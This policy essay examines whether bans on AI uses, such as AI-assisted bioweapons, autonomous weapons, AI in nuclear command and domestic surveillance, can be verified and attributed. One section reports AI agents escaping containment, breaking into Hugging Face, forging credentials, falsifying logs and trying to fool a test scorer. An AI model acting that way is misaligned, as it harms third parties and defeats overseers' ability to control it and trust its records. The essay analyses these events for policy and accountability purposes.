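The dispute over biological weapons is partly about whether states could verify a ban and partly about whether they want one. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality". He was writing in August, after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria.

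Lewis sets three conditions for any agreement on AI. The parties must see the same threat, as Soviet and American leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must all agree that it requires action, but he thinks China believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. They must also keep the number of participants small, which rules out starting at the UN. Lewis warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down, and recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

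Lewis doubts that verification is reliable, partly because the same equipment can have peaceful and military uses. Brewery equipment can also produce biological weapons, and negotiators once considered restricting breweries for that reason. He also considers inspection from a distance unreliable. He cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to show that it was making weapons. (Lewis describes them as biological, but the American claim concerned an ingredient of the nerve agent VX.) He also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change this.

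The campaign responds to this kind of pessimism by arguing that rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders, so they should at least be able to agree on red lines. It points out that states negotiated the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, despite deep mistrust. The biological weapons treaty only partly supports the campaign's case, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly broke it.

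Lewis's examples concern factories, but an agreement about AI could apply to the companies that build the models. Inspectors could then find out whether a new model gives novices detailed help with a pathogen without having to tell a brewery from a weapons plant. They would need the developer's consent, or a government that could compel the developer to cooperate, and they could do nothing about open-weight models already in circulation. A narrow rule on testing before release is therefore easier to check than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would still require inspectors to search for hidden laboratories.

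If biological weapons are hard to use, as Lewis claims, and so have little military value, governments give up little by agreeing not to let AI help anyone make them. Past bans have lasted best when governments gave up little. His claim is less reassuring about terrorists, who may not care whether they can control a weapon, and he offers no evidence that AI cannot help with the practical difficulties of using one. He also overlooks Japan's spreading of plague in China during the Second World War when he writes that nobody has used biological weapons apart from two small attacks.

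Lewis is more convincing about politics. Contacts between the US and Chinese governments since he wrote have been bilateral, as he would have predicted, and have produced no prohibition. The ban on AI-assisted biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Security Council would test Lewis's pessimism directly. Neither government has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors examine its models.

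## Could bans on military and domestic uses of AI be monitored?

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not whether someone is using it in a prohibited way. Some uses are much easier for outsiders to discover than others. Armed forces keep secret how they choose targets and control nuclear weapons, but someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image can report it to the police.

### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

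Altmann (2024) reports in *Verification Is Possible* that around 40 countries have armed drones. Usually a person watches the drone's video, chooses a target and gives the order to fire. An autonomous weapon would choose and attack targets by itself. Armies want such weapons mainly for their speed. A remote operator may need minutes to decide, and the radio link adds delay. Against an equally capable enemy, these delays could mean losing the target or the drone.

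The same drone can often operate either by remote control or autonomously. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. An inspector could ask to read the software, but armed forces would consider this much too intrusive. It would also prove little, since engineers could load a different version as soon as the inspector left.

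A ban on all armed drones would be far easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann thinks such a ban would also be best for security, but that it is too late for one because too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

Definitions also make monitoring harder. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), provisionally describes an autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Read literally, this includes a drone whose owner never switches on its autonomous mode. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would ban deploying or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, so it might allow the same drone if a person approved every attack.

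Secret development might be easier to notice than secret use. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that an army would struggle to hide a programme of that size. Their argument is plausible for a swarm designed to attack warships, but less so for a simple weapon. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home.

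### Sealing the record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards. A treaty would require a responsible person to control every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and would require the army to keep proof. In Altmann's 2024 version, the system works as follows:

1. A recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. A second recorder on the weapon notes when it fires.
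2. A device with a publicly known design, called a "glass box", stores the time and a short code calculated from the record.
3. The control station sends this code to the weapon, which stores it in a glass box of its own. This shows that the two were in contact and that the order came before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty body collect the codes during periodic visits or over a secure link. The army keeps the full records.
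5. Months later, the treaty body asks for the record of a particular attack and recalculates the code. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the record.

The code is a cryptographic hash. Changing a single bit of the record would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. The treaty body could therefore hold the hashes for every attack in a war without learning how the army fights. By the time it asked for a full record, the information should have lost its military value.

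The treaty body could audit attacks at random or in response to a suspicion. Suppose an army carries out 2,000 drone attacks, 40 of them without human approval. If auditors examined 50 attacks chosen at random, they would have a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 40. With 150 attacks, the chance would rise to 96%.

This calculation assumes that the army records all its attacks, which the codes cannot prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with an office assistant whose owner claims that a person approves every email it sends outside the firm. An auditor cannot tell from the assistant's own log whether any emails are missing, so the auditor needs an independent record, such as the log of a mail server that every message has to pass through. Confirming the owner's claim would require evidence about every email, although a single unapproved one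 would disprove it.

A battlefield has no equivalent of the mail server. An army could deploy unregistered drones without glass boxes, and its sealed records would still look perfect. The proposal is therefore better at helping an honest army answer a false accusation than at exposing a dishonest army.

Even a genuine approval may not establish human control. In Zhao's example, a click in a chat window counts only if it covers the specific recipient and attachment, although a person may approve several documents at once. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether a weapon's operator must mark each target or may just say "Go" when the machine presents a group. If an operator approved 60 targets in ten minutes, the record would show an average of ten seconds per target, but states could still disagree about whether that was human control.

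Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. This rule would be clearer than "meaningful human control", but it would restrict much of the software that armies use to find targets.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armies already record remotely controlled attacks. This is more plausible for large drones than for cheap, disposable ones. He suggests modifying the scheme for weapons that destroy themselves, so that they send their data to the control station before impact. But he acknowledges that engineers still have to develop and test the system, and that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat.

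He considers political will the main obstacle. Harack and colleagues similarly expect "severe political challenges" to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons. An army has more reason to object to a monitoring device in its drones than a data centre's owner has to object to one in the data centre, because drones can be moved anywhere and may be captured by the enemy.

### Evidence from the battlefield

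Investigators can gather some evidence of autonomy without the army's cooperation. Kallenborn suggests looking at how drones behave in combat and examining those that crash. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many, so investigators in a similar war would have plenty of wreckage to examine.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
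| Drones react faster than a person could | No person approved the attack | Investigators need good sensor data, and a treaty may exempt some defensive systems |
| Hundreds of drones attack together | Too few operators to control each one | The drones may be following routes set in advance |
| A drone cannot receive remote commands | Strong evidence that it operated autonomously | It may have flown to a fixed location without choosing a target |
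| A drone has no specialised AI chip | Strong evidence that it was not autonomous | An ordinary processor may be enough for simple target recognition |

The first three caveats would matter less if several kinds of evidence agreed. For example, fixed routes would not easily explain a swarm that changed course together in response to an unexpected event. But advanced military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators usually know less about the parts in these drones than about those in commercial models.

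A case in Libya shows how hard it is to settle an accusation. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence procurement agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. Sealed records might have settled the matter if the drone's operators had kept them and agreed to hand them over.

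All this evidence comes after an attack, so it cannot prevent the harm. Kallenborn does not expect it to deter every use of autonomous weapons, but he thinks it could discourage the worst uses if other states are prepared to punish them.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also bans blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its 128 parties agreed to develop an international instrument on these weapons over the next two years. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons states can forbid under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

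The parties did not decide whether the result would be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that states have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the final text uses "elaborate" because Russia refused to accept "negotiate". The parties must also agree on the instrument by consensus, so any of them can block it. Russia had already held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda.

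The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. Most states wanted a binding one. By Altmann's count, more than 100 had called for a treaty by 2024 and 10 were opposed. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome.

The difficulty of verification does not seem to have decided the result. Altmann observed in 2024 that it had played a much smaller part in this debate than in earlier arms control talks. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called limits on AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but also recommended looking for ways to verify them. Governments have sometimes used verification as a pretext for opposing an agreement. A working audit system would remove that pretext but would not make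 autonomous weapons less useful to armies.

States could still adopt a binding rule without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, although neither ban has a system for checking compliance. But armies give up little under these bans, or under the ban on blinding lasers, while they expect autonomous weapons to be quite useful.

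There may also be little time left for a preventive ban. In 2024 Altmann thought armies did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets, and that states might have only a few years to act. By the end of the Geneva conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said armies already had autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. If the talks take the full two years, they will end in late 2028.

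### Does human control of nuclear weapons need checking?

Auditing attacks afterwards would be of little use for monitoring a ban on AI in nuclear command, because the first attack audited could be the one that started a nuclear war. Few governments would allow inspections beforehand.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no provision for verification, but it may not need much, because each country has its own reasons to comply. A leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would give up authority over the most important decision in government and might die because of a software error. If China took that risk, the United States would be in greater danger, but copying China would not make it safer.

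A government gives up much less military advantage by keeping people in control of nuclear weapons than by keeping them in control of drones, because human control slows drones down and the slower army may lose battles.

A government that fears an attack on its leaders or missiles may want its forces to respond faster than people can. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation by passing on launch orders if an attack killed its leadership, although by most accounts duty officers still took part in the decision. A government with the same fear today could use AI to ensure retaliation.

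AI could also weaken human control without anyone formally giving it up. In the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, helping it interpret large amounts of data. This does not breach the 2024 principle, because analysing data is different from deciding to launch. But Kimball warns that faster operations may reduce human oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them.

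Suppose an AI system detects an apparent attack and ranks three responses, and the president has a few minutes to choose one. An inspector who saw the written procedure would find the required human approval, but could not tell whether the president would weigh the options or simply approve the one ranked first.

Self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect the two governments to keep launch authority in human hands, but a weaker reason to expect them to limit AI's influence on launch decisions. Outsiders cannot confirm that they do either, and wider nuclear talks have not solved this problem. *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

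### What American and Chinese experts proposed

The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (September 2026) described recommendations from unofficial talks between US and Chinese specialists. The recommendations would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking the other side's nuclear command and communications networks. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University, also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

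The ban on attacking command networks is easier to monitor than the ban on automated launch in one respect, because a state can look for intruders in its own network without access to its rival's. It would still have trouble showing that an AI system had acted without orders, just as investigators have trouble showing this about a drone.

The hotline would help with a different danger. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A call could give both sides time to find out what had happened, even if neither could check everything the other said. For this purpose, an explanation within minutes may be more useful than an inspection months later.

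The United States and China would have to agree on what human control means before any serious verification. Jiang worries that they could otherwise use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. For example, the United States might consider a person in control if they can cancel an attack, while China might insist that a person order it. Each could then honestly report that it was complying and accuse the other of a breach.

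### The November understanding on military decisions

Something similar may already have happened with the broader promise that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reported after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Lawder and Chiacu quote three considerably different versions of it from his CNBC interview.

Bessent first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which could cover every drone strike and perhaps the routing of supply trucks. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which might leave smaller attacks to machines. Finally, he described an agreement that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. Under that agreement, a general could approve an offensive and then let autonomous weapons choose their targets.

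Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, nobody can say which of Bessent's versions the leaders accepted. According to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

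The understanding could still serve as a basis for talks, and officials in each country could cite it when arguing against a risky project. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. But the broader versions cover weapons for which a secret breach could bring a real advantage, so the countries have weaker self-interested reasons to comply with them than with the 2024 nuclear principle.

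### Domestic harms and the people who notice them

A government can usually ban harmful uses of AI at home without worrying whether its rivals do the same. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) compare AI prohibitions with ordinary product safety rules. The United States banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, without needing to know whether the Soviet Union had banned them too. If another government uses AI to rate its citizens, those citizens suffer, but that government's army does not become much stronger.

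Some domestic uses of AI also affect other countries. Surveillance helps a state catch spies, and criminals can use AI impersonation to defraud people abroad. A government may therefore want other governments to enforce bans on these uses.

Evidence is easier to get than it is for weapons, though its source depends on the harm:

- Victims of impersonation may have messages, recordings and bank transfers, once they realise that someone has deceived them.
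- Abusive images are themselves evidence once offenders share them.
- People who receive a bad score may learn of it when an official refuses them a benefit, although they may not know that AI was involved.
- Surveillance cameras are visible, but outsiders often need leaked documents, purchasing records or a lawsuit to find out what software analyses the pictures.

Courts can order a government to explain its actions. In 2020, with no foreign inspectors involved, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using a system that flagged people as likely welfare fraudsters. Campaign groups had brought the case.

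This kind of monitoring works best in countries with a free press and independent courts. Where the government controls both, it can punish the people who would report a breach. A ban on mass surveillance is then especially hard to check, because the state breaking the ban also controls most of the evidence. Exiles and journalists abroad can expose some breaches, but they may have no court that will hear the case.

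### UNESCO's recommendation and the EU's bans

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI prohibits mass surveillance and social scoring, as Randolph and Rotenberg explain, but does not provide for inspections. The EU's AI Act addresses the same harms and applies in far fewer countries, but it has legal penalties.

| | UNESCO recommendation | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted by | 193 member states | The EU, for its 27 countries |
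| Legal force | Not binding | Binding since 2 February 2025 |
| Examples of what it bans | Mass surveillance and social scoring | Social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition at work or school |
| Who can act on a breach | No inspectorate; governments answer mainly to public criticism | Regulators and courts |
| Largest fine | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

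The wide support for the UNESCO text is good evidence that states will adopt an unverified ban on domestic uses of AI, but weak evidence about whether they will obey one. China, which has one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, was among the members that adopted it. The United States was not a member at the time. Governments have also accepted broad language in other texts. A UN resolution backed by the United States calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but leaves each state to decide which systems those are.

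The EU made its rules binding partly by narrowing them. The AI Act has no general ban on mass surveillance, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover some of the state surveillance that is hardest for outsiders to see.

As adopted, Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits eight practices. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*, count four absolute bans and four with exceptions. They describe the legal wording as vague, even though the European Commission has published guidelines on interpreting it. They also found that some bans require much more evidence than others.

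Suppose a call centre uses software to judge from employees' voices whether they are angry. A complainant mainly has to show what the software does and that the employer uses it at work, although uses for medical and safety reasons are exempt. An employee might prove this with a photograph of a screen. Someone who complains about a manipulative chatbot has to show that it used a prohibited technique, distorted people's behaviour, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Proving this could require company records and expert witnesses.

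The list is also slow to change. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the EU can amend it only through its ordinary legislative procedure, which can take several years. A new form of surveillance could spread widely in that time, though individual countries can pass their own laws against domestic harms while they wait.

### How well have regulators enforced these bans?

The bans in Article 5 took effect in February 2025, but the rules on fines applied only from 2 August that year. By December 2026, authorities had been able to impose fines for 16 months, which is too little time to judge whether the bans deter companies. A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million, but its managers will also consider how likely regulators are to fine it.

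Older privacy laws have a longer record of enforcement against one of the banned practices. The American company Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of pictures collected online. The New York Times revealed the extent of its business in 2020, and people in several countries complained to their regulators. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the company more than €90 million in total under the EU's data protection law.

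Journalists and members of the public gave regulators enough evidence to act, without a treaty or an inspectorate. Making Clearview stop was harder. The company had no office in the EU and disputed that European law applied to it, and the Dutch authority complained that earlier fines did not seem to have changed its conduct.

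## When a breach is noticed, can anyone show who is responsible?

Before other states can hold a government to a ban, someone has to show that a prohibited act took place, who carried it out, and that the government is legally responsible for it. Strong evidence on one of these points may not help with the others. After a chemical attack or a computer break-in, investigators may have to start without a suspect, whereas the European regulators who fined Clearview AI knew which company they were dealing with.

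### When does a state answer for private conduct?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces, police and intelligence services do, even when officers exceed their orders. It is not usually responsible for what private people or companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions in 2001, in articles that courts widely follow. A state is responsible for private conduct if it instructs, directs or controls the people involved, or if it later adopts their actions as its own.

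A state's control over an armed group is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the evidence did not show that American officials controlled the operations in which the abuses happened.

A state can also break international law by failing to act. Due diligence requires a government to take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to other states from its territory once it knows or should know about the danger. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania liable because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Governments disagree about whether this duty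 binds them in cyberspace.

A treaty can set a stricter rule. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space, even if the government gave no orders. Negotiators could write the same rule for companies that build advanced AI, but someone would still have to find out which company was involved.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Syria in 2014, but its mandate was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to name those responsible. The investigators blamed Assad's government for three chlorine attacks and one sarin attack, and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks.

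Earlier inspections helped attribute the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Chemists compared samples from the town with ingredients from the stockpile that Syria had declared in 2013, and found the same telltale impurities.

Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation in October 2017, two days before the investigators reported on Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November, and the investigation closed. Governments that wanted it to continue turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the parties to the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators in Syria, and the OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team.

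The team asks whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone carried out an attack, a lower standard than a criminal court's. For its report on the April 2018 attack in Douma, it used 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and simulations of how the gas spread. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders, killing 43 people. An air force is part of the state, so once the team had identified the aircraft, it was easy to establish Syria's legal responsibility.

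That report took almost five years. Syria refused to cooperate with the team, and Russia rejected its findings. The team considered and rejected the theory that rebels had staged the attack. But two former OPCW inspectors had disputed an earlier report on Douma, and their dispute gave Syria's allies a reason to dismiss the team's result.

The findings had few consequences while Assad was in power. In April 2021 the treaty's parties suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, which they had never done to a member before. The most forceful responses were missile strikes, which the United States and its allies launched within days of the Khan Shaykhun and Douma attacks, relying on their own intelligence rather than the investigators' findings.

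In July 2026, after Assad's fall, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In October the new government gave the organisation about 100,000 documents on Assad's chemical programme, the state news agency reported in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

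Syria is also moving towards criminal trials, which need a different kind of proof, because showing that the air force dropped a cylinder does not show which officer ordered it. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that prosecutors should not bring chemical weapons charges against a detainee unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence.

### How investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in

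In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a difficult test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's longer technical report, and Hugging Face's account.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI system | Apparently nobody |
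| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity at about this time |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | Responders link the activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy activity knocks out an internal service | OpenAI's security team finds a break-in, makes repairs and lets tests resume on 7 July |
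| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | OpenAI does not suspect its own agents |
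| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation | OpenAI, but not the link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. It used AI to sort its security alerts and then to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the agents ran on a company's hosted model or on an open-weight one.

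The link came from records that the two companies held separately. OpenAI explains in its technical report that its staff found Hugging Face login credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. When they contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. An attacker could plant a server name to frame someone else, but it would be much harder to plant matching evidence inside both companies.

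OpenAI made the connection a week after the break-in ended and 55 days after its agents first reached the internet without permission. It accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Its first public statement (2026) named the models but did not specify what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside, as the cybersecurity news site The Record pointed out. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

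### What the investigations concluded

OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

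The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and saw about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. They could therefore explain the agents' conduct in detail without judging whether the company had been negligent.

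The UN's scientific panel on AI published its findings on 21 September in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel concluded that no human had directed the individual steps. It also noted that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but the panel was more worried that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

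In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that this treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary liability. They have a point about responsibility, because a company can be at fault for what its agents do without having ordered it, and the warnings in May, June and early July are the kind of evidence a court would examine. But the panel's question about training also matters, because a company that only repaired its network might see the same behaviour again.

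None of this makes the United States responsible in international law. The issue became less hypothetical on 23 September, when, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. Nothing public suggests that the US government directed the agent. Under the general rules, the United States would be responsible for such an intrusion only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. In early July it could have argued that it had no way of knowing, since OpenAI's own leaders did not understand what was happening. That argument would be harder to make about a similar break-in today.

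### States, open models and other hard cases

The Hugging Face case was unusually easy to solve because the culprit kept good records, searched them and confessed. A secret state programme would probably do none of these things. If one had been responsible, Hugging Face would still have known about the break-in, but its best evidence might have been a server name that nobody recognised. Intelligence agencies sometimes solve such cases, though slowly. The WannaCry attack disabled computers around the world in May 2017, and the United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December.

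An attacker might instead modify an open-weight model and run it privately. No developer would then have a record of its use. Experts might recognise the underlying model from the agents' behaviour, but this could mislead them. If someone in Europe attacked an American company with a Chinese open-weight model, the evidence about the model would point to China. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking abilities soon.

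| Culprit | How hard is it to identify? | Would a state answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Syria's air force | Hard: years of forensic work | Yes, because it is part of the state |
| OpenAI's agents | Easy once the two companies compared records | Probably not under the general rules |
| A secret state AI programme | Very hard: the culprit holds the best evidence | Yes, if anyone can prove it |
| A private attacker with a modified open-weight model | Hard: no developer has records of its use | Only if a state directed or adopted the attack, or failed to take reasonable steps against it |

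An earlier case falls between these. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers.

Anthropic was well placed to show that someone had misused its model, because the hackers' instructions passed through its systems. The link to China was harder for outsiders to assess. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to check its claims, and Beijing denies sponsoring hackers. OpenAI's announcement was easier to believe because the company was accusing itself. An American company that accuses the Chinese government needs to show much more of its evidence, and doing so may reveal how it catches hackers.

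### What would make attribution easier?

Better logs would help most when the developer is willing to cooperate. They have to be kept where agents can't tamper with them, since the agents in the OpenAI case tried to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found faked output, all of it on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), in a post about the investigation, adds that agents changed some action logs, but that the investigators did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts. Developers could also deposit hashes of their logs with an outside body, as Altmann proposed for drones, though the hashes would also miss anything left unrecorded.

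Companies could also compare records sooner. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, the matching evidence already existed, but four days passed before anyone connected it to the break-in. A treaty could require major developers to search their logs within a day of a victim's request. But the victim would have to share details of its investigation with a possible culprit, so a neutral body might need to do the matching.

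With agent identifiers, an agent would present a signed code showing which company ran it, and websites would keep a record. This would help show who was responsible for ordinary accidents, such as a shopping agent flooding a website with orders. But an agent using stolen credentials would be unlikely to identify itself, and OpenAI's agents stole a signing key and forged administrator credentials. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to distinguish those agents from people.

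Identity checks by cloud providers would help investigators trace attacks that use open-weight models. An attacker who needs hundreds of agents may have to rent chips, and the provider could then give investigators the customer's name. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024. They would not identify an attacker who used a front company, hacked another customer's account or owned enough chips, any of which a state programme could easily do.

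A standing investigation body could start work without an invitation. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, these would establish which models and safeguards were involved, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

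A body that investigates breaches would need a legal right to records, which METR and Redwood did not have. It would also have to choose between preventing accidents and assigning blame. Air accident investigators try not to assign blame, so that pilots and manufacturers speak freely, whereas the OPCW's team exists to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. If one body did both jobs, companies might withhold evidence that would prevent the next accident. Separate bodies would be safer. The one that assigns blame should not depend on the Security Council for its mandate, because the first Syrian investigation ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal.

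### Does attribution deter anyone without punishment?

Syria is strong evidence that naming a culprit may not be enough to prevent further attacks. In August 2016, joint UN-OPCW investigators first blamed Assad's government for chlorine attacks. Less than eight months later, the government's air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun.

The earlier example of a state that gains 10 by cheating and risks a penalty of 40 shows why. Suppose that other states have an 80% chance of noticing a breach, a 50% chance of identifying the culprit if they do, and a 25% chance of punishing a culprit they have identified. The expected penalty is only 4 (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 40), so the state cheats. Perfect attribution would double this to 8, still less than the gain of 10. If states also became twice as likely to punish, the expected penalty would rise to 16 and exceed the gain. Better forensic tools are therefore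 much more useful to governments that are willing to punish the culprits they identify.

Attribution has other uses, though. A state may lawfully take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, only against the responsible state, so a victim that blamed the wrong state could itself break the law. Quick and credible attribution could also stop a government from retaliating against a rival for something a company's runaway agents did. The new US-China incident channel might help if each side trusted what the other told it.

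Companies may also respond to attribution more readily than governments do. Within five days of linking its agents to the break-in, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible, although no regulator had ordered it to. OpenAI had customers to keep and good reason to fear that its agents would break in again, whereas Assad's government had already endured years of accusations and still had Russia's protection.

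## What should be done about severe harms that cannot be verified?

Verifiability is a better guide to what form a rule should take than to whether a harm deserves a rule. Four of the harms named in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* are both potentially catastrophic and hard to detect: AI in nuclear command, autonomous weapons, self-replication, and systems that nobody can shut down. If states adopted only the bans they could verify, they would probably leave out all four.

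### Objections to letting verifiability decide

States that choose prohibitions by how easily they can verify them may ban only the harms that are easiest to measure. The Future Society reports that several experts at its London meeting objected to the AI industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts, because it could keep governments from ever addressing systemic harms. The experts were discussing psychological manipulation, whose effects differ from person to person and often appear late.

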